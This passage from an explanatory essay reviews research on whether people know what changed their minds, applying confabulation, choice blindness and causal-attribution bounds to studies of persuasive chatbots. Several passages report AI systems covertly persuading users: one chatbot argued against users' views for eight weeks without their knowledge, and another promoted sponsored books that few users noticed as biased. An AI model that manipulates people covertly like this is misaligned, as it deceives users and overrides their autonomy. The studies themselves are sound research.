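# Choice blindness and source misattribution in tests of persuasive AI

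## Why people may not know what changed their minds

People who change their minds after talking with an AI system cannot always say that they changed, or what changed them. Attributional accuracy is the degree to which their reports of what changed their minds match the actual cause. Suppose a woman rates her support for a cap on rents at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later she discusses housing for 15 minutes with a chatbot that argues for the cap, and then rates her support at 60. When an interviewer asks whether the conversation changed her view, she says that it didn't really, because she has always thought that tenants needed protecting and the chat only filled in some detail. Her answer is sincere, but it doesn't fit her first rating. If similar people who chatted about something else did not change their ratings, the conversation is the most likely cause of her change.

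The number a participant marks measures her attitude, meaning how far she is for or against something. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) define persuasion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. An interviewer who asks the participant what changed her mind is relying on her introspection, the direct inspection of her own mind, rather than on inference from other evidence. If her answer is sincere but false, she is confabulating, which means giving a false reason or memory without intending to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, argues that people often do this when asked about their attitudes or choices.

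The rent case is invented, but it closely resembles a 1973 experiment by the psychologists Goethals and Reckman. They put high-school students into small groups to discuss the busing of children to integrate schools. The students in each group shared the same view, except for one who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued against it. Most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it afterwards. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall the opinion they had given a week or two earlier, and warned them that their answers could be checked against the original forms. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered well. Those who had switched recalled, on average, that they had originally opposed busing, and no student said that the discussion had changed his position.

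### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

That study is one of many that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the starting point for most later work on the subject. Its best-known experiment came about partly by accident. Under the guise of a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out clothing in shops and tried to influence passers-by through the smell of the garments. The smell had no effect, but the position of the garments did. In one version, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

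When asked why they had chosen as they did, none of the 52 participants mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewer asked directly about position, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, sheerness and weave sound like reasons for liking stockings, while position on a table does not. But the four pairs were identical, so they did not differ in any of these features.

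"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people answer a "why" question by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering how they decided. They base these judgements on general theories about behaviour that they mostly share with the people around them. A person who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

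If this account is right, an outsider with the same theories, but no access to the person's mind, should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. Each version included or left out details such as her good looks, her excellent grades or a cup of coffee she had spilled. Participants then rated her and said how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would sway a reader. Readers and outsiders agreed closely on all four ratings, with correlations between .77 and .99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, readers' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly (.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (.98). For ratings of how much they liked her, readers' reports had a correlation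 of −.31 with the true effects.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that even a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This rule is relevant to every test of self-knowledge.

People also missed real influences and reported ones that had not affected them. Some participants memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%, but people almost never gave the pairs as a reason. They talked instead about the box or what their mothers bought. When the experimenters then suggested the pairs as a cause, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, and for some words far more people claimed to have been influenced than could have been. In a separate study, 55%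 of people who watched a film next to a noisy power saw said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had not. Researchers who only count how many people admit to an influence would therefore count people who merely accepted a suggestion as having recognized a real influence.

Nisbett and Wilson were more open about their article's weaknesses than its reputation suggests. They chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied being influenced by an item's position because they didn't want to look foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate.

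### The replies, and what survives them

Smith and Miller replied a year later in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a form that no finding could refute, had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had defined causes in a way that meant participants could not know them. The last complaint has some merit, because an experimenter learns that the spilled coffee mattered by comparing readers who saw it in the file with readers who did not, whereas each reader saw only one file and had nothing to compare it with. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics, and when they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. They thought it more useful to ask when people have access than whether they have it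 at all. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier studies was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offers a theory of when people's reports of their own thinking are inaccurate. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer instead of remembering one, which is how Ericsson and Simon explain the inaccurate reports in the literature. On this view, people are more likely to answer from memory when they are asked right after the event what they were thinking than when they are asked later for general reasons. A specific answer is also better evidence of memory than simple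 agreement. Someone could agree that she broke a problem into smaller goals without remembering it, but if she names the goals and they fit the other evidence, her answer is hard to explain except by memory.

The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings case tests what people know about the psychological causes of a decision, not their introspection of the deciding, and that sceptics have therefore misread it. This argument may well succeed in defending introspection, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot changed her mind, because she is asking about causes.

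The strongest recent evidence that people know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Reported and fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and of 0.57 when the choices were between films. A panel of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. In a test similar to Nisbett and Wilson's own, observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights clearly less well than the participants did. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a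 paper on training introspection, acknowledges that it is difficult to rule out completely that people infer their weights rather than introspect on them, but the participants' advantage over informed observers is hard to reconcile with the view that people have no special knowledge of their own choices.

However, the conditions favored accurate self-reports. Participants could see the attributes, knew from the start to watch how they chose, and faced no attempt to persuade them. Even so, only 35% to 47% correctly identified the whole method they had used to turn the weights into choices (guessing would have given about 17%).

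The broad version of the 1977 claim, that people have little or no access to why they judge as they do, therefore looks too strong, but a narrower version survives. People can often report the considerations they deliberately weighed. They are bad at identifying influences they did not pay attention to or would not have thought of as causes, and the reasons they give in those cases can sound just as good. The woman in the rent case may reliably report which argument she found convincing but be unreliable about whether she was moved by that argument or by the order and amount of what she read.

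### Choice blindness and source monitoring

Choice blindness is failing to report that someone has secretly switched one's recorded choice or opinion, and often giving reasons for the switched version. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They used a card trick to hand participants the photograph of a face they had just rejected, and participants detected at most 26% of the switches. In the stockings experiment, position swayed the shoppers as a group, but nobody can tell which shoppers it swayed, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. In a choice blindness experiment, the experimenter knows what each participant chose, so if a participant praises a feature that only the substituted face has, that feature cannot be the reason for the original choice. In *How something can be said about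 Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was often cited, but that no experimental programme was then continuing its work.

Source monitoring refers to the mental processes people use to judge where a memory or an idea came from. In the standard account, set out in a 1993 review by the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, memories generally carry no label naming their source, so people infer it from the memory's qualities, such as how much sight, sound and setting it contains, or whether it includes the effort of thinking something up. The inference is usually good enough, but when it fails, the result is source misattribution, in which people remember an idea but credit it to the wrong source. Someone who recalls that rent caps keep older tenants in their homes, but has forgotten reading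 it on a screen, may believe she thought of it herself.

Choice blindness concerns what people believe their own view was, and source monitoring concerns where they believe an idea came from. A person can get one right and the other wrong. The woman might remember that she began at 30 and still believe she thought of the decisive argument herself. Or she might credit the chatbot with every argument it made, but insist that she had already agreed with all of them.

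### How persuasive AI is, and what attitude scores leave out

This matters because chatbots often change people's minds. The largest recent trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Averaged over the first two experiments, AI moved them 13.9 points further than a control chat about a non-political topic. In an analysis that pooled all three, elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, had an effect of 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI's. Of the people who began opposed to the position and talked with an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

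Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

An earlier synthesis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (a gap of 0.02 standard deviations). It compared AI with people, however, and did not measure whether AI persuades at all. The search ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve estimates came from single messages, many of them written by models as old as GPT-3. The studies' results also varied a good deal. AI seems to have been about as persuasive as people in those studies, and the models of 2025 and 2026 seem to be ahead in live text conversation.

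AI conversations had a similar effect on shopping choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking with an AI that promoted it, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. Voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also shifted opinions, even when the model had no instruction to change them. A person who correctly believed that the system was not trying to persuade her could therefore still be wrong to conclude that it had not changed her view.

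In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, people seemed to be moved mainly by the number of claims they were given. The average number of checkable claims per conversation largely predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, and the claims did not have to be accurate. An AI limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, did no better than debaters who had trained against it. If the number of claims was the main cause of the change, it is rather like the position of the stockings, because a participant asked for her reasons is likely to name an argument instead.

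The trials compare average attitudes before and after conversations, which shows that the conversations moved a group but not whether the people in it noticed or knew why. Hackenburg and colleagues also had participants rate their partners, for example on the strength of their arguments and on how much the participants had learned. But they neither told participants whether the partner was an AI nor asked them to guess, since most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. This is a sound reason in a persuasion study, and it shows that testing people's self-knowledge can interfere with measuring persuasion.

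People's ratings of how much they learned from an AI are similar to reports of how much it influenced them, but not the same. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also tended to be the ones people said they had learned most from, with a correlation of 0.87 across 15 experimental conditions. Because this correlation is between averages, many individuals could still have learned a lot without changing their attitudes, and many others could have changed theirs while thinking they had learned nothing. The study also found that the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so attitude scores alone don't fully measure persuasion.

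Two participants' support for the rent cap might both rise from 30 to 60. One says that she used to be against it and that the chatbot's figures on evictions persuaded her. The other says that she has always been in favour. A study that records only the before and after ratings counts these as the same result.

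## Deciding what a correct report would be

The participant who says she has always favoured the rent cap is wrong, because she rated her support at 30 before the conversation. The participant who credits the chatbot's figures on evictions is right that she changed, but she could be wrong about why. Her support might have risen to 60 that week without the chatbot, or something else in the conversation might have raised it. Before scoring her answer, a researcher has to decide which question it answers and what would make it true.

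Nisbett and Wilson distinguished three things people may not know: that a stimulus was there, that they responded, and that the stimulus affected their response. For conversations with an AI, we need to ask five questions.

| Question | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|
| Did my view move? | Her view after the conversation differs from her view before it. |
| Did the conversation move it? | Her view would have ended up somewhere else without the conversation. |
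| What in the conversation moved it? | Her view would have ended up somewhere else if that part had been missing and the rest had stayed the same. |
| Where did this idea come from? | She names the place where she actually got it, such as the chatbot, a newspaper or her own thinking. |
| Was the AI trying to move me? | The AI was following an instruction, or pursuing a goal, to shift her view. |

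It is easiest to check whether a participant's view changed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated an issue from 0 to 100 on three items, explained their attitude in a text box, and then talked with an AI or read a message from one. Afterward they rated the issue again and gave a rationale for any shift. The two ratings show whether a participant's view changed unless the difference is small, since someone who marks 50 and then 53 may not have changed her mind.

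The text box also helps show where an idea came from. If the woman wrote about evictions before the chat began, she did not get that idea from the chatbot. But if she didn't write about them, she may still have had the idea.

A person's view can change for reasons other than the conversation, such as a friend receiving an eviction notice the same afternoon. A conversation can also have an effect even when the view stays the same. Suppose the woman had just read a hostile article that would have taken her from 30 to 20, but the chatbot's arguments kept her at 30. She could correctly say that her view had not moved, but she would be wrong to conclude that the conversation had no effect.

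Whether the AI was trying to influence a participant depends on its instructions and goals, not on whether it succeeded. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations on average, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. A participant who said "it was trying to change my mind, but it didn't" may well have been right on both counts. An AI can also influence people without trying to, as in *The AI's Poker Face*.

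People can also be content with a choice and wrong about how they made it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants could keep the product they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI kept their product about as often as everyone else, and only 22.3% of them reported perceiving any bias.

It is harder to establish what in the conversation persuaded the reader. Researchers can randomly vary the AI's instructions, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* did. Telling the model to rely on information shifted attitudes more than other instructions did, but in one of the studies an information strategy was the least effective at changing behaviour. So the answer depends on which outcome is measured, and it applies to a type of conversation without identifying the sentence that persuaded a particular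 reader.

### The outcome nobody observes

The effect of the conversation on one person is a difference between two ratings:

Y(with the conversation) − Y(without the conversation)

Y(without the conversation) is her counterfactual, which is what she would have thought at the same moment if the conversation had not happened. If she ends at 60 and would otherwise have been at 45, the conversation accounts for 15 of the 30 points she moved. "It changed my mind" and "I was heading that way already" would then both be partly true. But she either had the conversation or she didn't, so nobody, including her, observes both ratings.

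Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the problem with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the first claim only for the highest dose, and it found that neither of the two women whose cases it examined closely had established the second. Dawid and Musio point out that in such a case we know the patient took the drug and developed diabetes, but not whether one led to the other. A researcher who has the full transcript of a chat and both ratings is in the same position.

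Yamamoto, in *Understanding the Past*, makes the same distinction for political science. A causal effect is defined for everyone, whatever happened to them. Causal attribution applies only when the suspected cause and the outcome both occurred, and it is correct if the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Persuasion trials estimate causal effects, but answering "What changed your mind?" requires a causal attribution.

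Even the counterfactual is ambiguous. Dawid and Musio ask whether the patient should imagine taking no Lipitor, half the dose, or the same dose for two years instead of three. "Without the conversation" could also mean a chat about something else (the comparison Hackenburg and colleagues used), an hour with a search engine, or a talk with the same AI when it isn't instructed to persuade. A participant who says she would have reached the same view anyway may be imagining that she had looked up the evidence herself. She could be right about that and still be wrong about the comparison the researcher has in mind. The researcher therefore has to specify the alternative in the question (a later section covers the exact wording).

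### What an experiment implies about the people in it

Random assignment solves the problem of the missing rating for groups. If chance alone decides who talks with the persuasive AI, the control group shows roughly what the others would have thought without it, and the difference between the groups estimates the average effect. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), most experiments in the field assign each participant to a single condition in this way. But an average effect of zero could mean that the AI did nothing, or that it won over 30 people and put off another 30.

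The average does put limits on what can be true of individuals, and a made-up example shows how. Researchers randomly assign 200 people to two groups of 100. With the AI, 60 of 100 move toward its view, and without it 40 of 100 do. Treat the groups as perfectly matched, so that 40 of the people who talked with the AI would also have moved without it. Each of those 100 people then belongs to one of four kinds:

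- *persuaded*: moves with the AI but would not have moved without it
- *moving anyway*: moves either way
- *pushed away*: does not move with the AI but would have moved without it
- *unmoved*: does not move either way

The 60 people who moved are those the AI persuaded plus those who would have moved with or without it. The 40 who would have moved without the AI are that second group plus those the AI pushed away. The persuaded therefore outnumber the pushed away by 20. The data don't determine how many were pushed away, since all three rows below produce the same 60 and 40.

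| Pushed away | Persuaded | Moving anyway | Unmoved | Share of the 60 movers who moved because of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | one third |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | one half |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | all |

The number pushed away cannot exceed 40, because only 40 people would have moved without the AI. So between one third and all of the 60 moved because of it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formula for these limits. They call the quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Under random assignment, its lower limit is the difference between the two rates divided by the rate with the cause, here (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60, or one third. Its upper limit is the share of people without the cause who did not have the outcome, divided by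 the rate with the cause, and capped at 1. Here that is 0.60 / 0.60, or 1. Tian and Pearl proved that no analysis can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions.

If the AI pushed nobody away, the answer is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is easier to accept for some poisons than for persuasion, since a pushy chatbot can put off people who were changing their minds on their own. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess among the exposed, here one third, as the probability that the exposure caused an individual's outcome. The top of the range isn't realistic either, because the AI would have had to determine every person's outcome, in one direction or the other.

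Suppose 55 of the 60 movers say they would have moved anyway. At most 40 of them can be right, so at least 15 are wrong. This minimum doesn't depend on monotonicity. If the AI kept 10 people from moving who otherwise would have, only 30 of the movers would have moved anyway, and at least 25 of the 55 are wrong.

However, the argument doesn't show which people are wrong, and it is much weaker against the opposite mistake of crediting the AI with a move that would have happened anyway. If all 60 said that they would not have moved without the AI, we could not use the figures to show that any of them were wrong, because the upper limit is 100%. We could say that at least 40 were wrong only if we assumed that the AI pushed nobody away. A plausible total also doesn't show that the individual answers are accurate. Forty people might say that they would have moved anyway, which is the right number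 if nobody was pushed away, but all 20 of the people the AI persuaded might be among them. The example also ignores chance, which can easily make two groups of 100 differ by several people, so a real study would need larger groups.

### Narrowing the range

Dawid and Musio show how to calculate the limits separately for people who differed before the treatment, which can narrow the range. Suppose that half of each group began undecided and half began firmly opposed. Among the 50 undecided people, 45 move with the AI and 15 without it. Among the 50 opponents, 15 move with it and 25 without it. The totals are still 60 and 40, but now the AI must have persuaded at least 30 of the undecided movers, and it must have stopped at least 10 opponents from moving who otherwise would have. Across both halves, the AI persuaded between 30 and 50 people, which is between one half and five sixths of the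 movers. Without the split, the range was from one third to all of them. At most 30 of the movers would have moved anyway, so if 55 say they would have, at least 25 are wrong. The cruder analysis could establish only 15.

A close reading of the transcript may not settle the rest, even though every step looks like persuasion. The woman reads the eviction figures, writes that they surprise her, asks for more and then raises her rating. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) examined how much observing such intermediate steps can narrow the limits on the probability of causation. In one of its examples, observing any number of favourable steps might raise the lower limit only from 50% to 58%, and the upper limit stayed at 100%. More detailed causal knowledge can narrow the limits further, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) sets out a way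 to use it even when it is incomplete.

A trial's figures may also not apply to people who chose to talk with an AI. Tian and Pearl show this with invented data on a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which suggests that it caused only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. When people choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. Combining the two sets of figures shows that the drug caused both of the users' deaths, because everyone who would have died without it had avoided it. People who ask a chatbot for advice on housing policy may differ just as much from the people whom a researcher assigns to discuss it.

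To learn about one person, a researcher can repeat the experiment on her. Doctors do this in N-of-1 trials, where the same patient gets the treatment in some periods and a comparison in others, often in random order. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) notes that standard methods work if the effect is immediate and transient. Persuasion is a poor fit because the woman can't unread an argument about rents, but the researcher can use a different issue each time. Suppose she discusses 10 randomly chosen policies with a persuasive AI, has unrelated chats before rating 10 others, and moves toward the AI's view on 7 of the first 10 and 3 of the rest. The best estimate is that the AI caused at least 4 of her 7 changes, but the comparison doesn't identify which 4, and it rests on only 10 issues of each kind.

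This works only under assumptions that Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*. In the simplest case, the assumptions are that earlier treatments don't affect later outcomes and that the person responds in the same way throughout. These would fail if she grew wary after three conversations, or applied what she learned about rents to a question about property tax. Piccininni and colleagues show that an analysis can allow for carryover and trends, but only with explicit assumptions about how they work. Even then, the result is an average for a person like her, not the effect of one particular conversation.

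*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which each participant had several conversations on different questions, which the researchers picked based on the participant's earlier answers. That suited their purpose, but researchers estimating one person's susceptibility should also randomly choose the issues she discusses with the persuasive AI.

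### When another cause would have been enough

So far the AI has counted as a cause only if the person would not have moved without it. Courts sometimes call this the "but for" test, and it can fail when there is a backup cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees her shoot and doesn't fire. The dictator would have died anyway, so her shot fails the test even though it killed him. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing the chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depended on her shot, so her shot counts as a cause.

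Suppose the woman's sister was going to send her the same eviction figures that evening, and they would have had the same effect. She would then have supported the cap by the next morning even without the chatbot. She could correctly say both "I would have come round anyway" and "the chatbot persuaded me", but a researcher who scores the second statement against the counterfactual will mark it wrong, even though it accurately describes what happened. The 15 errors in the example are still errors because those people made a claim about what would have happened without the AI.

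The sister's message also shows that a claim about what view the woman would have held anyway must specify a time. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes people who would have fallen ill at the same moment without an exposure from people who would have fallen ill later. The chatbot had made a difference to the woman's view at four in the afternoon, but it no longer did by breakfast.

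Two arguments in one conversation may each be enough to move her. An experimenter who removed either one but not both would find no effect, and might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would have left her at 30. The question "what in the conversation moved you?" then has no single correct answer, and she shouldn't lose marks for naming only one of the arguments.

There may also be no fact about what she would have done. Lewis allowed for causes that only raise the chance of an effect, such as turning up a dial that makes an explosion more likely. Perhaps the woman had a 40% chance of moving without the AI and a 60% chance with it. Sorting people into four kinds assumes that each of them definitely would or definitely would not have moved.

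### The cause of a belief and the reason for it

When people explain a belief, they often mean to say what supports it, not what produced it. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that much of the research on confabulation confuses the two. His example is Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading although he believes he grades purely on merit. In a bad mood, he marks an essay down for lack of structure. Sandis says that the lack of structure really is his reason, because it is what he acted on, and that his mood explains why it struck him so forcefully. He interprets the stockings experiment in the same way. The position of a pair may have led a shopper to think it was better made, but her reason for choosing it was its supposed quality.

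A reason can also come to sustain a belief that something else produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten how they learned it, so whatever first gave them the belief no longer sustains it.

Suppose that the sheer number of claims in the chat took the woman from 30 to 60. Over the following week she thinks about the eviction figures and comes to rest her view on them. Asked why she supports the cap, she cites the figures, and she is right. Asked where she got them, she names a newspaper, but the transcript shows that the chatbot supplied them and she had never seen them before. This is source misattribution, and it doesn't make the figures a worse argument or any less her reason. If she adds that the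 figures are what changed her mind, she is wrong about that too. (How much such mistakes matter morally is a separate question.)

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's reason, and the choice of account affects the scoring. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists several accounts. On one, it depends on whether the consideration seems to the person to be a good reason for the belief. On another, it depends on whether she would revise or give up the belief if she lost that reason. These two accounts give different answers in Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer, who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does, but it would not convince him without the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still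 give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because the cards alone determine what the lawyer believes.

Researchers could test the account based on losing a reason more directly by telling the woman that the eviction figures were mistaken and seeing whether her support falls. If it stays at 60, the figures were probably not the basis for it, although she may have had a second argument that was sufficient by itself.

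Sandis's distinction defends only people who report the consideration they acted on, and he allows that they may deceive themselves about their reasons soon afterwards. It does not cover the participants in choice blindness experiments who praised a feature that only the substituted face had, or someone who says what she would have believed without the chatbot. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* (2018) observes that even philosophers who think we have privileged access to some facts about our own minds doubt that these include the causes of our attitudes.

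## Testing whether people notice that their view has moved

A researcher can test whether a participant notices that her view has moved by recording her view before and after the conversation, then asking what her first answer was. The woman in the rent case would probably recall an answer much closer to 60 than to 30.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, argue against simply asking people how much their views have changed, though it would be quicker, because nobody can judge a change accurately without remembering where they began. They point to research on polarization, such as a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and reported that their views had become more extreme. According to Wolfe and Williams, evidence for this effect comes mostly from such self-reports,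 and comparing ratings from before and after tends not to confirm it. So people may also report changes that didn't happen.

### Three experiments

Psychologists already knew that people who write an essay against their own view, and believe they chose to write it, tend to shift toward what they wrote. Bem and McConnell (1970) recorded people's attitudes, had them write such an essay a week later, and then asked what their attitude had been the week before. Control participants answered accurately. The essay writers' attitudes had shifted substantially, but they reported that their old attitude was the same as their new one. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that people had changed their attitudes without experiencing the change. However, these participants had persuaded themselves, which is quite different from being persuaded by a chatbot.

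In Goethals and Reckman's busing experiment, students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, and later took part in a discussion in which someone else tried to change their minds about it. The discussion turned most of the supporters against busing and made the opponents less opposed to it. The opponents remembered having been much more favourable to busing than they had been, and the original supporters remembered having been more opposed to it than the original opponents remembered being. Most students said that the discussion had made them more aware of the issues or had supported their original position.

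Wolfe and Williams studied students' belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Students rated this belief from 1 to 9 at the start of a semester, and Wolfe and Williams invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Six to 11 weeks later, 128 students in one experiment and 117 in another read a text of about 1,900 words that presented research on one side of the question. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then circled on a second sheet the answer they remembered giving at the start of the semester. Students whose text contradicted their belief moved about 1.8 points toward the middle of the scale, and remembered starting about 1.3 points closer to the middle than they had.

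Understanding the text didn't seem to help the students recall their first answer accurately. Wolfe and Williams tested how well they recognised its sentences and how much of its evidence they could list, and neither score was reliably related to the accuracy of their recall.

### An index of recall

We can compare such errors across studies by dividing the error in a person's memory by the distance her view has moved:

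index = (recalled prior − actual prior) / (present view − actual prior)

The "prior" is the first rating. Suppose a man rates the rent cap at 30, rates it at 50 after the conversation, and recalls his first rating as 45. His rating has moved 20 points and his memory is off by 15, so the index is 15/20, or 0.75. An index of 0 means perfect recall, and 1 means he believes nothing has changed. The index is negative if he exaggerates the change, so it would be −0.5 if he had recalled 20. An index above 1 means he thinks he moved in the opposite direction.

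This index can be calculated from Wolfe and Williams's averages, although they did not use it themselves. They reversed the scores of students who believed in spanking, so 1 is the most extreme belief on either side and 5 is "unsure".

| Experiment and text | First rating | Later rating | Recalled first rating | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text contradicting the belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.75 |
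| 1, text agreeing with the belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| 2, text contradicting the belief | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 0.75 |
| 2, text agreeing with the belief | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

The students who read a contradicting text remembered, on average, about a quarter of the change in their views. Each of them may have remembered a quarter of it, or one in four may have remembered all of it and the rest none. A study should therefore also report how many people recalled any change in the correct direction.

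The students who read a text that agreed with them had the worst index, although they remembered more accurately. Their recall was off by only 0.42 points in both experiments, but their views had moved so little that this error was as large as the change.

The same thing happens with individuals. If someone moves from 30 to 32 and recalls 35, the index is 2.5, and if he recalls 25, it is −2.5. Had he moved 20 points, the same five-point errors would have given 0.25 and −0.25. If he hasn't moved, the index is undefined, which would be a common problem in AI studies. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which examined how people judge flattering chatbots, participants changed their ratings in only about 37% of discussions, so the rest would have no index. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), most participants stayed where they were or moved by one point on a seven-point scale. If someone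 moves one point and recalls a whole number, the index must also be a whole number, so it can't show that he remembered part of the change.

Dividing the whole group's average memory error by its average movement, with movement toward the AI's view counted as positive, is safer than leaving out everyone who barely moved. Leaving them out still keeps the people whose ratings jumped by chance.

### Why the test needs a comparison group

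The first rating also appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the index, a problem that averaging does not solve. A man whose usual view of the rent cap is about 40 might carelessly mark 30 on the first day. If he marks 40 two weeks later and recalls having marked 40 the first time, his index is 1, although nobody has persuaded him of anything and he remembers his usual view correctly.

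The risk is greater when researchers select people for their extreme answers, as Wolfe and Williams did, because some of those answers are flukes and the next ones will tend to be more moderate. Even the students who read a text that agreed with them became slightly more moderate, which the text probably didn't cause. The problem also weakens Wolfe and Williams's finding that the students whose ratings changed most were the worst at remembering their first rating. They measured both the change and the memory error from that first rating, so a careless first answer would increase both.

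The remedy is a comparison group that answers the same questions at the same times but has no persuasive conversation. Researchers then subtract its average memory error and average movement from those of the persuaded group. Suppose the comparison group moves from 30 to 34 and recalls having started at 34. Using the persuaded group's figures from the earlier example, the index falls from 0.75 to (15 − 4) / (20 − 4), or 0.69. Wolfe and Williams had no such group, but the students who read an agreeing text can serve as a substitute. Subtracting their averages lowers the index from 0.75 to 0.68 in one experiment and to 0.62 in the other. Most of the bias remains, though an agreeing text isn't neutral, because it could have strengthened some students' beliefs.

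The control group's activity in the meantime also matters. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence people's views on policy, the control group talked with a chatbot told to discuss only travel. Otherwise, participants who had just answered policy questions might have brought up the same issues. The control group in *The AI's Poker Face* instead recorded a short statement of their own views, which let the researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about the topic. In a test of recall, however, making this statement would let the control group rehearse their first view, and the people who talked with the AI would look forgetful by comparison.

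### Why people misremember their earlier view

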